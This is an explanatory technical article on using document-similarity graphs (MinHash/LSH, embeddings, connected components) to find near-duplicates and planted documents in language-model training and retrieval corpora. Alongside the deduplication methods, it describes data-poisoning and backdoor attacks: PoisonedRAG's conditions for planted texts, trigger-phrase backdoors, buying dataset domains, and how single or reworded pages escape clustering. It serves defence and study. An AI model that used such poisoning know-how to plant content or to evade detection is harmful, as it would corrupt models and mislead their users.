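# Clustering document-similarity graphs to find near-duplicate and poisoned documents in training and retrieval corpora

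## What is a document-similarity graph, and what is it meant to find?

In a document-similarity graph, each document in a collection is a point, and a line joins any two documents that are similar enough. Clustering the graph means dividing its points into groups, with strong lines inside the groups and weak lines, or none, between them. People who assemble text for large language models use these groups to find repeated pages, and security researchers use them to look for pages that an attacker has planted. Neither search can succeed by inspecting documents one at a time, because a page with two hundred copies looks like any other page on its own.

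### A corpus of eight documents

A corpus is a collection of texts that a model learns from or searches. A small example might contain eight web pages. Pages R1, R2 and R3 are copies of one company's press release on three news sites. One site cut the last paragraph and another added its own footer. One person wrote pages P1, P2 and P3 and planted them to spread the false claim that a certain bicycle helmet failed its safety test, wording the claim differently each time. U1 is a recipe for lentil soup and U2 is a ferry timetable, and they are unrelated to each other and to the other pages.

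Eight documents make 28 pairs. In this example, each pair has an invented similarity score between 0 and 1. The score reflects meaning as well as wording, because a measure that only counted shared word sequences would score the planted pages as dissimilar. Among the press releases, R1 and R2 score 0.97, R1 and R3 score 0.95, and R2 and R3 score 0.94. Among the planted pages, P1 and P2 score 0.86, P1 and P3 score 0.83, and P2 and P3 score 0.81. Every other pair scores below 0.40. The graph has a line between each pair that scores above 0.80, so it consists of a triangle of press releases, a triangle of planted pages and two isolated points.

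Graph theory supplies the vocabulary for this picture, and von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets it out for similarity graphs of any kind. Each document is a node (von Luxburg writes "vertex"). Each line is an edge, and its weight is the similarity score of the two documents at its ends. The degree of a node is the sum of the weights on its edges:

d_i = Σ_j w_ij

where w_ij is the weight of the edge between documents i and j, or zero if there is none. R1 therefore has degree 0.97 + 0.95 = 1.92, P3 has degree 0.83 + 0.81 = 1.64, and the soup recipe has degree 0. If the edges carry no weights, the degree is simply the number of edges, which is 2 for the six pages in the triangles. In these terms clustering is the search for a partition of the nodes in which edges within a group weigh much and edges between groups weigh little.

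A connected component is a maximal set of nodes that can all reach one another along edges. The toy graph has four: the two triangles and two single documents, the recipe and the timetable. A clique is a set of nodes in which an edge joins every pair. Both triangles are cliques. Two documents joined by an edge also form a clique, so *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for detecting planted documents, counts only cliques of three or more.

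Whether a connected component is also a clique can depend on the similarity cut-off. At 0.80, the three planted pages are both. Raising the cut-off to 0.82 removes the edge between P2 and P3. The pages are still one component, because P2 connects to P3 through P1, but they no longer form a clique. An analyst who collects components will still find the three pages together, while one who collects cliques of three will find only the press releases.

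### What a group may turn out to be

The press releases are near-duplicates, which are documents that are the same apart from small changes such as edits, cuts, boilerplate or scanning errors. Most near-duplicates are unintentional. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for removing duplicates from very large text collections, gives the example of a scientific paper that exists both as a preprint and as a conference publication with a few editorial changes. Even a single version can yield different texts, because extracting text from a PDF introduces different errors from extracting it from a web page, and optical character recognition adds more. A test for byte-for-byte identity misses all of these. The reasons for finding near-duplicates are largely economic, since repeated text makes training more expensive and fills a search index with entries that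 add nothing, but *LSHBloom* also cites damage to the trained model.

Templated pages look much like copied pages on the graph, but they come from writing a form once and filling in its slots many times, as with shop-branch pages, product listings or standard legal notices. *Detecting Near Duplicates in Software Documentation* (2017) deals with this sort of text and sorts its groups by whether their members vary in one, two or three places. Those places may hold everything a reader wants. Two pages of a drug reference could differ only in a name and a dose, so a high similarity score would be a poor reason to discard one of them.

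Coordinated content consists of documents that a single actor or a group working together publishes as if they came from independent sources. The helmet pages fit this description if they appear on three sites under three invented bylines. They may also be poisoned documents, which someone plants in a corpus to change what a model learns or answers. (Several papers say "malicious document" or "malicious text" instead.) A page can be both, because the first term describes how it was published and the second its intended effect on a model. A campaign aimed only at human readers is coordinated but isn't poisoning, even if a model later takes in its pages by accident.

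### Training corpora and retrieval corpora

The effect a planted page can have depends on how a model uses the corpus. A model learns from a training corpus by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once training ends, the model no longer uses the documents themselves, so deleting a page from the corpus does not undo its effect on the weights.

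A retrieval corpus supplies documents to a trained model when it answers a question, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. First, a retriever uses a neural network to convert the question and every document into vectors, called embeddings, and picks the k documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The model then receives the question and those k documents, and uses the documents to write an answer. This process doesn't change the model's weights, so a document can affect an answer only if the retriever picks it, and deleting a harmful document prevents further harm.

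In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes two attacker capabilities. Training data control is the ability to insert or modify training samples, and resource control is the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in while running. An attacker can sometimes gain either one by publishing on the open web. Some publishers distribute training datasets as lists of web addresses rather than texts, and NIST describes how an attacker might buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. For retrieval corpora, Zou and colleagues mention malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news, purpose-built websites and, for a company's private collection, an insider.

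The attack on training corpora that researchers discuss most is the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an attack that makes a model misbehave only under a specific condition, such as when the user's message contains a trigger phrase. The model might then produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with a harmful request it would ordinarily refuse. Routine testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase. NIST also lists targeted poisoning, which alters a model's behaviour on particular queries.

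An attacker who poisons a retrieval corpus usually wants the model to give a specific wrong answer to a chosen question, and plants texts that lead it to that answer. Zou and colleagues use the question of who runs OpenAI, with "Tim Cook" as the attacker's answer. The helmet pages would work the same way. They would affect the answer when somebody asks whether the helmet is safe, but a user who asks about ferries would still get the correct timetable.

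### Why planted documents might resemble one another

Every use of the graph described so far assumes that documents made for the same purpose resemble one another more than unrelated documents do. This is true of copies almost by definition. The assumption needs an argument when the documents are planted, and there is a fairly good one for the retrieval setting.

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever has to pick it for the target question, and the model has to produce the target answer when it reads the text. Several texts written for the same question must therefore all lie close to that question and all support the same answer. Geometry turns the first requirement into a minimum similarity. Retrievers often measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If P1 and P2 each have a cosine of 0.9 with the question, each lies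 about 26 degrees from it, so the two pages are at most 52 degrees apart and their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. That is only a floor, and the content they share should push the real figure higher. (It also holds only for the embedding model in which one measured the angles, and a defender may be using another.)

Attackers also have a reason to plant several texts. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks of the PoisonedRAG type work only when the retrieved documents include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. Jin and colleagues base CleanBase on this pressure on attackers to plant many consistent texts.

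The argument has gaps. Honest pages about the helmet's safety test also lie close to the question, so they tend to lie close to one another and to the planted pages. An attacker who needs only one document leaves no group to find, and NIST cites one such attack, called Phantom. The argument also does not apply to training corpora, where no question has to retrieve the text. For one of their backdoors, Souly and colleagues build each poisoned document from the opening of a different ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. These documents serve the same purpose, but the trigger may be the only wording they share, so whether an edge would join them depends on the similarity measure.

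Even where the assumption holds, it supports only a conclusion about origin. Three pages that score above 0.80 with one another probably share a source, a template, an author or at least an event, but this doesn't establish that anybody meant harm. In the toy corpus, all 28 scores could be the same if the press release were a fabrication that a fraudster placed on three sites, and P1, P2 and P3 were honest reports by three local newspapers on a helmet that really did fail its test. The graph would be identical, so no algorithm that receives only the graph could distinguish this story from the original one. Telling them apart takes other information, such as who published the pages, when, and whether the claim is true.

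### Counting the mistakes

In the original example, three documents are poisoned and five are harmless. At a cut-off of 0.80, a rule that flags every document in a clique of three or more flags six documents, the three poisoned ones and the three harmless press releases.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents the rule wrongly flags, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false negative rate is the share of poisoned documents the rule misses, here 0 out of 3. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 3 out of 6, or 50%. (Jin and colleagues use "Precision" differently, for the proportion of malicious documents among those the retriever returns for the target questions.) At the cut-off of 0.82, the planted clique breaks up while the press releases stay together. The false positive rate remains 60%, the false negative rate rises to 100% and precision falls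 to zero.

Someone who already knows which pages were planted can adjust the rule to flag only those. Returning the threshold to 0.80 and ignoring edges above 0.90, on the ground that pages that similar are plain copies, flags exactly the three planted pages. But this rule would miss an attacker who pasted one page onto three sites, and it would wrongly flag three newspaper reports that described the same event in their own words.

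Precision also depends on how rare poisoned documents are, which the toy corpus doesn't show because three of its eight documents are poisoned. In a corpus of one million harmless documents and 500 planted ones, a detector that catches all 500 and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest would flag 20,500 documents. Of these, 20,000 would be harmless, so precision would be about 2.4%. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged documents. Deleting 20,000 harmless pages may lose little information if other pages contain it too, but accusing 20,000 publishers of running a campaign would be indefensible.

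## How is the graph built when a corpus is too large to compare every pair?

The toy corpus had 28 pairs, few enough to score by hand. A corpus of n documents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling its size roughly quadruples the work. Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large datasets, calculates that one million documents form about 5 × 10^11 pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million comparisons per second. At the same speed, ten million documents would take more than a year, and five billion, a realistic size for a web corpus, would take about 400,000 years.

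People who build large graphs therefore use a fast procedure to pick out the small fraction of pairs that are likely to be similar, score only those, and treat every other pair as unconnected. The procedure can use the documents' wording or their embeddings, and this choice largely determines which edges the graph can contain.

### Word sequences and signatures

The usual way to find documents with similar wording is MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH). It first turns each document into a set of overlapping word sequences, called shingles or n-grams. The sentence "the helmet passed its safety test on Monday" contains six three-word shingles, from "the helmet passed" to "test on Monday". Replacing "its" with "every" changes three of them. The two versions then share three of the nine shingles that occur in either, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/9, or 0.33. In a page of 500 words,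 the same one-word edit would change 3 of 498 shingles and leave a similarity of about 0.99.

Pipelines define shingles differently. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, uses five-word shingles, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) uses three-word shingles, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), another multilingual corpus, uses five-character shingles. Longer shingles make the measure stricter because each altered word changes more of them.

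The second step shrinks each set to a short list of numbers. A hash function converts a shingle to a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle. MinHash applies one such function to every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Ignoring accidental collisions, the probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because each distinct shingle in the two documents combined is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the documents' minimums match if both contain that shingle and differ otherwise. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two documents combined.

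One hash function yields only a match or a mismatch, so pipelines repeat the process with 64, 112 or more functions. The list of minimums is the document's signature, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates the similarity J. With k functions, the standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* gives this as about 0.06 for 64 functions and a similarity of 0.5. Halving the error requires four times as many functions. The signatures are small. Leskovec estimates that storing 100 numbers for each of 100,000 documents takes 40 MB.

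### Bands and buckets

Signatures make each comparison faster but don't reduce the number of pairs to compare. LSH reduces that number. It splits every signature into b bands of r numbers each and, for each band, sorts the documents into buckets so that documents with the same r numbers land together. Two documents become a candidate pair if they share a bucket in at least one band, so each document is compared only with others in its buckets rather than with the whole corpus.

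The chance that a pair with similarity s becomes a candidate follows in four steps. A single number matches with probability s. All r numbers in a band match with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. At least one band therefore matches with probability

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Leskovec works through the case of 20 bands of 5 numbers. For a pair with similarity 0.8, one band matches with probability 0.8^5 = 0.328. No band matches with probability 0.672^20, about 0.00035, so about 99.96% of such pairs become LSH candidates. For a pair with similarity 0.3, one band matches with probability 0.00243, and the chance of becoming a candidate is 4.7%. Plotted against similarity, this chance forms an S-shaped curve. With b bands of r numbers, the curve is steep near (1/b)^(1/r), here about 0.55, where the chance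 is a little under two thirds.

More bands give a pair more chances to match, and longer bands make each match less likely. Published settings vary. *SomaliWeb v1* uses 16 bands of 4, while *FineWeb2* and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* both use 14 bands of 8. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of pre-1918 Polish texts, uses 8 bands of 8, and *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a language model for the manufacturing industry, uses 20 bands of 20. The percentages below are calculated from these settings using the formula.

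| Bands × numbers per band | Where used | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 4 | *SomaliWeb v1* | 64% | 99% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 20 × 5 | Leskovec | 47% | 97.5% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 14 × 8 | *FineWeb2* | 5% | 56% | 92% | 99.96% |
| 8 × 8 | *Wieszcz-XIX* | 3% | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| 20 × 20 | *ManufactuBERT* | under 0.01% | 2% | 21% | 93% |

(*SomaliWeb v1* reports 0.984 for its own setting at a similarity of 0.8, but the formula gives 0.9998.) A stated threshold can thus mean different things. *Wieszcz-XIX* defines a duplicate as a pair with a similarity of 0.8 or above, but its banding misses almost a quarter of the pairs at exactly 0.8. The paper acknowledges this and calls its figure for duplicate text, 0.225% of the corpus, a lower bound.

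### From candidates to edges

Documents that share a bucket become candidate pairs, and most pipelines check each pair before drawing an edge. *SomaliWeb v1* computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* compares the full signatures and requires an estimated similarity of at least 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training data of a recent language model, describes checking candidates by normalized edit distance, which is based on the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. Unlike Jaccard similarity, this measure accounts for word order across the whole document. These checks remove pairs that share a bucket by chance, but they can't recover similar pairs that never shared one.

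Some tools also skip comparisons inside a bucket. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes two widely used examples, the code released with the SlimPajama dataset and NVIDIA's NeMo Curator. Both compare one document in each bucket with all the others but don't compare the others with each other, so a bucket of five copies takes four comparisons instead of ten. This has very little effect on deduplication. On a sample of one million news articles, the set of duplicates that the SlimPajama code found had a Jaccard similarity of 0.998 with the set from an exhaustive comparison. SEDD's own method, which compares all pairs in a bucket, scored 0.966.

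The graph can lose more than that test shows, because the test counts documents, not edges. Five copies with four edges that form a star around one document are still one connected component, but no three of them form a clique. A clique search like CleanBase's would find nothing there unless other bands supplied the missing edges.

SEDD's advantage is speed. Son and colleagues ran all three tools on 100 GB of news text, about 30 million documents. The SlimPajama code took almost six hours on 64 processor cores, NeMo Curator took 17 minutes on four V100 GPUs, and SEDD took 135 seconds on the same four GPUs. On a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, SEDD finished in 2.9 hours on 32 of these GPUs (about 93 GPU-hours) and spent 87% of that time comparing signatures.

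### A filter that keeps no edges

Storage can be a tighter limit than time, because an ordinary LSH index holds an entry for every document in every band. Khan and colleagues measured this on 39 million scientific papers. Standard MinHash LSH needed more than 37 hours and over 200 GB of disk. Their own system, LSHBloom, needed three hours and 11 GB, which is about 12 times the throughput. (Their projections for larger corpora are harder to use. They put the standard index at 277 TB for five billion documents in one place and at 46 TB for ten billion in another. Scaling the measured 200 GB in proportion gives about 26 TB for five billion.)

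LSHBloom replaces the buckets with Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record a value, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a value later, the program checks the bits at the positions the same functions pick. If any bit is 0, the value is certainly new. If all are 1, it has probably occurred before, although there is a small chance that other values set those bits.

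LSHBloom has one filter for each band. It adds up the r numbers in a band, reduces the sum to a single integer and looks that integer up in the band's filter. If it gets a hit in any band, it marks the document as a duplicate. If each filter gives a false hit with probability p, at least one of b filters does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^b. The user can make this probability as small as storage allows. On a labelled test of 50,000 papers, LSHBloom came within 1% of standard MinHash LSH on F1, a score that combines precision with recall (the share of true duplicates found).

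The saving comes from not recording which documents have been seen. When R2 arrives after R1, a hit shows that some earlier document shared a band with R2 but not which one, so there is no edge from R2 to R1 and no graph to cluster. This may be enough for deduplication, where the program can keep the first copy and drop the rest, but it destroys the evidence needed to find planted documents. If an attacker pasted one page onto three sites, the program would admit the first copy and reject the other two, leaving a single planted page in the corpus that looks like any other.

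### Embeddings and nearest-neighbour search

Hashing also fails to join documents that have the same meaning but different wording, such as the three planted helmet pages, whichever bands are chosen. Their embeddings may lie close together if the embedding network gives similar vectors to texts with the same meaning. The network processes each document once, and comparing two documents then takes only one cosine calculation.

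These networks accept a limited amount of text, so long documents have to be truncated or split. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) embeds only the first 512 tokens of each article. *ManufactuBERT* splits a document into pieces of 512 tokens and averages their vectors. The first method would miss a false paragraph near the end of a long page, and the second would dilute it by averaging.

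The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, but GPUs have made it practical to compare every pair in larger corpora than before. Silcock and colleagues did this for ten million newspaper articles in about three hours on one GPU. A billion articles would take 10,000 times as long, or roughly three and a half years.

Beyond that size, builders use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest vectors without checking all of them. One common type of index divides the vectors into clusters and searches only those with centres nearest the query. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes another, the hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) index. It links each item to a limited number of close neighbours and arranges the items in layers, with a few in the top layer and all of them in the bottom one. A search starts at the top, moves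 repeatedly to whichever neighbour is closest to the query, and drops down a layer when it can get no closer. In the bottom layer, it examines a fixed number of items and returns the closest. Raising that number finds more of the true nearest neighbours but makes the search slower.

An HNSW index is a graph of documents whose links let a search move through the collection. A link may join two documents that have little in common, so this graph is not the document-similarity graph.

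### Which pairs receive an edge

Once candidate pairs are scored, a rule is needed to turn the scores into edges. The simplest is a threshold graph, which joins every pair above a fixed similarity, such as the 0.80 used in the toy corpus. The alternative is a k-nearest-neighbour graph, which joins each document to the k documents most similar to it, even if their similarity is low.

Nearness in the second sense need not be mutual. With k = 2, the soup recipe in the toy corpus must have two nearest neighbours, even though no page scores 0.40 with it. Suppose they are the ferry timetable and press release R1. R1's two nearest neighbours are R2 and R3, so R1 is on the recipe's list but the recipe is not on R1's. Von Luxburg's tutorial gives two variants for deciding whether to draw an edge in such cases. The "either" variant draws an edge if at least one document is on the other's list, so it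 would join the recipe to R1. The "mutual" variant requires each document to be on the other's list, so it would leave the two unconnected.

The value of k also limits the size of a clique. In a mutual graph with k = 10, no document has more than ten edges, so 200 identical pages cannot form a clique of more than 11. Silcock and colleagues avoided the problem by combining a large k with a similarity threshold. Their software could not search by distance on a GPU, so they retrieved the 900 nearest neighbours of each article and deleted every pair below the threshold. In their labelled data no article had more than 200 copies, so 900 neighbours were enough for the method to work like a plain threshold.

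### The NEWS-COPY test

The best evidence on how hashing compares with embeddings is still an experiment that Silcock and colleagues published in 2022. Measuring recall requires a collection in which every duplicate is known, and no one can find them all by hand in a web crawl, so the experiment used old newspapers. Local American papers took much of their content from wire services such as the Associated Press, and because news dates quickly, copies of a story appeared within days of one another. Annotators could therefore check a single day's papers exhaustively.

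The resulting dataset, NEWS-COPY, contains 27,210 articles from the front pages of 973 newspapers between 1920 and 1977, with 122,876 duplicate pairs. For the evaluation days, the researchers first grouped articles whose five-word sequences overlapped by at least 1%. Trained students then separated articles that had been wrongly grouped, merged groups that belonged together, and reviewed every article that remained ungrouped. Two articles counted as duplicates if they came from the same original, however much an editor had cut them or a scanner had garbled them, but not if they were independently written reports of the same event, such as a fire.

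True duplicates shared little exact wording. Their mean Jaccard similarity was 30% with three-word shingles and 23% with five-word ones, and 19% of the pairs had no sequence of ten words in common. A pair with a similarity of 30% has a 4.7% chance of becoming a candidate with 20 bands of 5, and about a 0.1% chance with the 14 bands of 8 that *FineWeb2* uses.

The researchers compared four methods. LSH counted matches among MinHash values. N-gram overlap computed the exact Jaccard similarity of all pairs. The third method was a bi-encoder, an embedding model they trained on labelled pairs to place duplicates close together. The fourth, re-ranking, used a bi-encoder to shortlist candidates for each article, then applied a cross-encoder, a slower network that processes both texts of a pair together.

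They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index. To compute it, take every pair of articles and check whether the proposed grouping agrees with the true one, either by putting the pair together in both or by keeping it apart in both. The share of pairs on which they agree is the Rand index (RI). It is nearly useless here, because only 54,996 of the 101 million pairs in the test set were duplicates, and a program that found none of them would agree with the truth on 99.95% of pairs. The adjusted version removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

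ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

A perfect grouping scores 1, a random grouping scores 0 on average, and the program that finds nothing also scores 0. Silcock and colleagues multiply these scores by 100.

| Method | ARI | Without community detection | 1930 only | 1974 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | 73.7 | 67.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| N-gram overlap | 75.0 | 70.2 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Bi-encoder | 91.5 | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
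| Re-ranking | 93.7 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

N-gram overlap compared every pair and scored only 1.3 points higher than LSH, so on these texts the errors came mostly from relying on shared word sequences and much less from hashing's approximations. The results by year support this. LSH came within 10 points of the bi-encoder on the cleaner scans from 1974, compared with 28 points on those from 1930.

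To beat LSH, the bi-encoder needed training on what counts as a duplicate in this collection. An off-the-shelf embedding model trained to recognise similar meaning scored 70.0, below LSH. Even after training, the bi-encoder's false positives were mostly texts with similar meaning. Of the 50 that the researchers examined, 48 were different articles about the same story. A search for planted pages can also flag legitimate pages like these by mistake.

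The second column of scores shows how much the groups depended on community detection, which looks for clusters with many edges inside and few between them (the next section explains how). Using connected components instead lowered the score by 6.0 points for LSH, 4.8 for n-gram overlap and 1.7 for re-ranking, but did not lower it for the bi-encoder. The hashed graphs evidently contained more false edges joining separate groups, and community detection removed some of them.

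False edges became a bigger problem for LSH at scale. On the ten million articles, the researchers used 15 bands of only 2 numbers each and treated any pair that shared a band as duplicates, with no further check. By the formula, a pair with a similarity of 0.1 has a 14% chance of sharing a band. LSH took under four hours and the bi-encoder almost twelve, but the LSH groups averaged 11.6 articles, compared with 6.4 for the bi-encoder and 6.3 in the labelled data.

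The comparison is less certain on modern web text because it lacks complete labels. Among 13 million online news articles, the bi-encoder placed 902,019 in duplicate groups, and a stricter form of hashing placed 81,994. The researchers checked samples of the groups that only one method had found. About 20% of the sampled bi-encoder groups were wrong, compared with 44% of the sampled hashing groups.

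### More recent comparisons

Later work also indicates that hashing misses many near-duplicates, but tests this less rigorously. *CuraWeb* (2026), a system for preparing web text, runs MinHash LSH and then clusters the embeddings of the remaining documents. The second stage still found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the worst of them 99.96% of the content was redundant. *CuraWeb* judged this from the spread of similarity scores and manual spot checks, so it did not measure how often the embeddings are wrong. *ManufactuBERT* also follows MinHash with an embedding method, SemDeDup, and the two together removed about 80% of its initial collection.

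*Wieszcz-XIX* describes how a clean transcription and a poor scan of the same nineteenth-century book, with its old spelling, have so few word sequences in common that MinHash treats them as unrelated. Lowering the similarity threshold can recover some noisy copies. Khan and colleagues ran tests on scientific papers, where the duplicates came from different PDF extraction tools or from cutting the text short. They got the best results from MinHash with single words as shingles and a threshold of 0.5, but it still found only 70% to 90% of the duplicates.

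Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a duplicate. Son and colleagues leave embedding search out of their comparison because, they argue, deduplication concerns direct overlap of tokens. That is reasonable if the goal is to avoid paying to train on the same text twice, but much less so if the goal is to find an attacker, who can ask a language model to reword each copy.

### Pairs that nobody compares

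Every shortcut in this section leaves some similar pairs uncompared. Bore and colleagues measured this loss on three million web pages. They first compared every pair of signatures, which took five days, to find all duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.7, and then ran faster methods on the same pages. A standard LSH pipeline from IBM found 92% of these duplicates in two hours. HNSW search from a widely used software library found 61% with its usual distance measure and 51% with Jaccard similarity. The researchers attribute the lower figure to ties, because so many documents get the same score that the search has no good direction to move in. Their own system, FOLD, changes the form of the signatures to break these ties. At 30 million documents, it found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that the LSH pipeline found, at up to eight times the speed. That percentage does not account for duplicates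 that the LSH pipeline missed.

Dividing a corpus by subject loses pairs more systematically. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (Škorić and Palma, 2026) looks for template-generated articles in seven South Slavic Wikipedias. It compares articles only within a shared category and splits any category with more than 3,000 articles into smaller chunks. Splitting a category of 6,000 articles into two equal chunks leaves about half of its pairs uncompared. This probably has little effect on the paper's results, because an article can belong to several categories, and because the method scores each article by its three closest matches and a mass-produced article has hundreds. Three planted pages, however, may have only each other as close matches, and the method never compares them if the attacker files them under three different subjects.

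SemDeDup has the same weakness. It first clusters the embeddings and then compares pairs only within each cluster, so two similar documents in different clusters get no edge.

Clustering can sometimes group documents despite a missing edge, but it cannot recover the edge. Suppose an attacker plants three lightly edited copies of a page, each with a similarity of 0.7 to the others, in a corpus that uses 14 bands of 8. Each pair has a 56% chance of becoming a candidate. If the three chances were independent, which is only roughly true, all three edges would appear 18% of the time. At least two edges, enough to form a connected component, would appear 60% of the time. Because of edges lost before clustering, a search for cliques would therefore miss this group about four times in five, and a search for components about two times in five. The same rate of loss would have little effect on a group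 of 200 copies.

A builder can estimate the loss by comparing every pair in a sample, as Bore and colleagues did, but random sampling is a poor way to find small groups. A 1% random sample of documents keeps both documents in a given pair one time in 10,000, and all three members of a planted trio one time in a million. Son and colleagues met this problem when they tested SEDD, and drew their samples to keep groups of duplicates together, which they could do because they already had a way to find the groups.

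## How are linked documents turned into groups, and when do unrelated ones get merged?

Most deduplication pipelines take the connected components of the graph as their groups. *FED* (2025), a framework for deduplicating large text datasets, lists this as one of the four steps of MinHash deduplication, after finding duplicate pairs and before choosing which documents to keep. NVIDIA's *Fuzzy Duplicate Removal*, a manual page for NeMo Curator, gives the same order. Components are quick to compute and need no settings beyond the similarity threshold. But the method treats every edge as a true match, so one wrong edge can merge two groups of any size.

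### Union-find

A ninth page in the toy corpus, N, shows how this happens. It is a weekly news roundup that reprints much of the press release and repeats the false claim about the helmet. N scores 0.82 with R1, 0.81 with P1 and below 0.80 with every other page, so it adds two edges to the graph.

The usual algorithm for finding components is union-find. Every document starts as the root of its own group. The program goes through the edges in any order and looks up the roots of the two documents each edge connects. If the roots differ, the program merges the two groups by making one root point to the other; otherwise, the documents are already in the same group.

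In the toy corpus, the edges R1–R2 and R1–R3 make R2 and R3 point to R1. The edge R2–R3 changes nothing, because both pages already have R1 as their root. In the same way, P1 becomes the root of the planted pages, and the roundup, N, joins R1's group. When the program then reads the edge N–P1, it finds that N's root is R1 and P1 is its own root, so it makes P1 point to R1. This merges the press releases, the planted pages and the roundup into one group of seven.

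The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges. The program stores little more than one pointer per document, but the pointers don't show which edge caused two groups to merge. An analyst who finds press releases and planted pages in the same group needs the original list of edges to trace the problem to N.

Union-find gives the same groups as single-linkage clustering. Single linkage also starts with every document in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the most similar pair of documents, one from each group, until no such pair scores above the threshold. Two documents therefore end up together exactly when a chain of pairs above the threshold connects them, which is also the definition of a connected component. In the toy corpus, the last merger joins R1, R2, R3 and N to the three planted pages. Of the 12 pairs between those two groups,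 11 score below 0.80, but single linkage considers only the most similar pair.

### Chains of similar documents

A chain can also form when every edge is correct. Suppose a web page always shows the latest 90 shingles of a running text, and a crawler saves it once a day for ten days. Each day, ten new shingles replace the ten oldest. Call the first three copies A, B and C. A and B share 80 of the 100 shingles found in either, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.80. B and C also score 0.80. A and C share 70 of 110, so they score 0.64. If the graph joins documents that score 0.80 or more, it links A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

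Similarity keeps falling along the chain. Copies three days apart score 0.50, and the first and tenth share nothing, yet all ten form one connected component. A pipeline that kept only the first copy would delete half of the chain's distinct shingles, even though no remaining page contains them.

For Jaccard similarity there is a limit to how quickly this can happen. Shenoy, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset*, derive it from the triangle inequality, which holds for the Jaccard distance 1 − J:

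J(A,C) ≥ J(A,B) + J(B,C) − 1

If two documents are linked through a third by edges of 0.80, their similarity is at least 0.60. Each further edge of 0.80 lowers this minimum by 0.20, so it reaches zero after five edges. Similarity can fall faster with embeddings. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so two edges can span about 74 degrees, where the cosine is 0.28.

Scores from a trained classifier may not obey this limit. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from entity resolution, the task of deciding which database records describe the same thing. One record describes a restaurant called Sakura Sushi in Portland, with its address and telephone number. Another describes a Sakura Sushi in Seattle. A third contains only the name, so it conflicts with neither and scores 0.91 with the first and 0.88 with the second. Connected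 components merge the two restaurants, although the program never compared them directly. A short, generic page might similarly link unrelated documents in an embedding graph.

LLM360, a project that develops open language models, argues in the blog post *why legacy bucket unionization breaks lsh minhash dedup* that deduplication shouldn't merge overlapping buckets. It proposes keeping at most one document from each LSH bucket instead. If A and B share one bucket while B and C share another, the program can drop B and keep both A and C. Merging the buckets into one component would leave only one of the three.

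### The damage from one false edge

Suppose two unrelated groups each contain 1,000 copies of a page. Together they contain 999,000 pairs of duplicates. One false edge between the groups merges them and adds a million wrong pairs, which lowers pairwise precision from 100% to about 50%.

Large groups are also the most likely to get such an edge. If the similarity measure wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, two groups of ten documents have 100 pairs between them and a 0.01% probability of at least one false edge. Two groups of 1,000 have a million pairs between them, which raises the probability to 63% if the errors are independent. After they merge, the combined group has more pairs with every other group, so another false merge is more likely.

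Checking the similarity of candidate pairs before linking them matters more than its small effect on single pairs suggests. In 2024, NVIDIA's pipeline computed the Jaccard similarity of candidate pairs before it looked for connected components. A later version made this check optional. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the program converts LSH buckets directly into edges when the check is skipped. Dissimilar documents that share a bucket by chance then also get an edge, which puts them in the same group.

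### An audit of six corpora

Documents can also nearly all merge into one group when every edge is correct, if the edges represent different kinds of relation. Zheng and Xu (2026) tested this on six collections of instructions and similar texts in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*. They were concerned with how data is split into training and test sets. If near-duplicates appear in both sets, a model can score well on the test by remembering its training data, so researchers often keep each connected component within one set. Such a split is impossible when one component contains most of the data.

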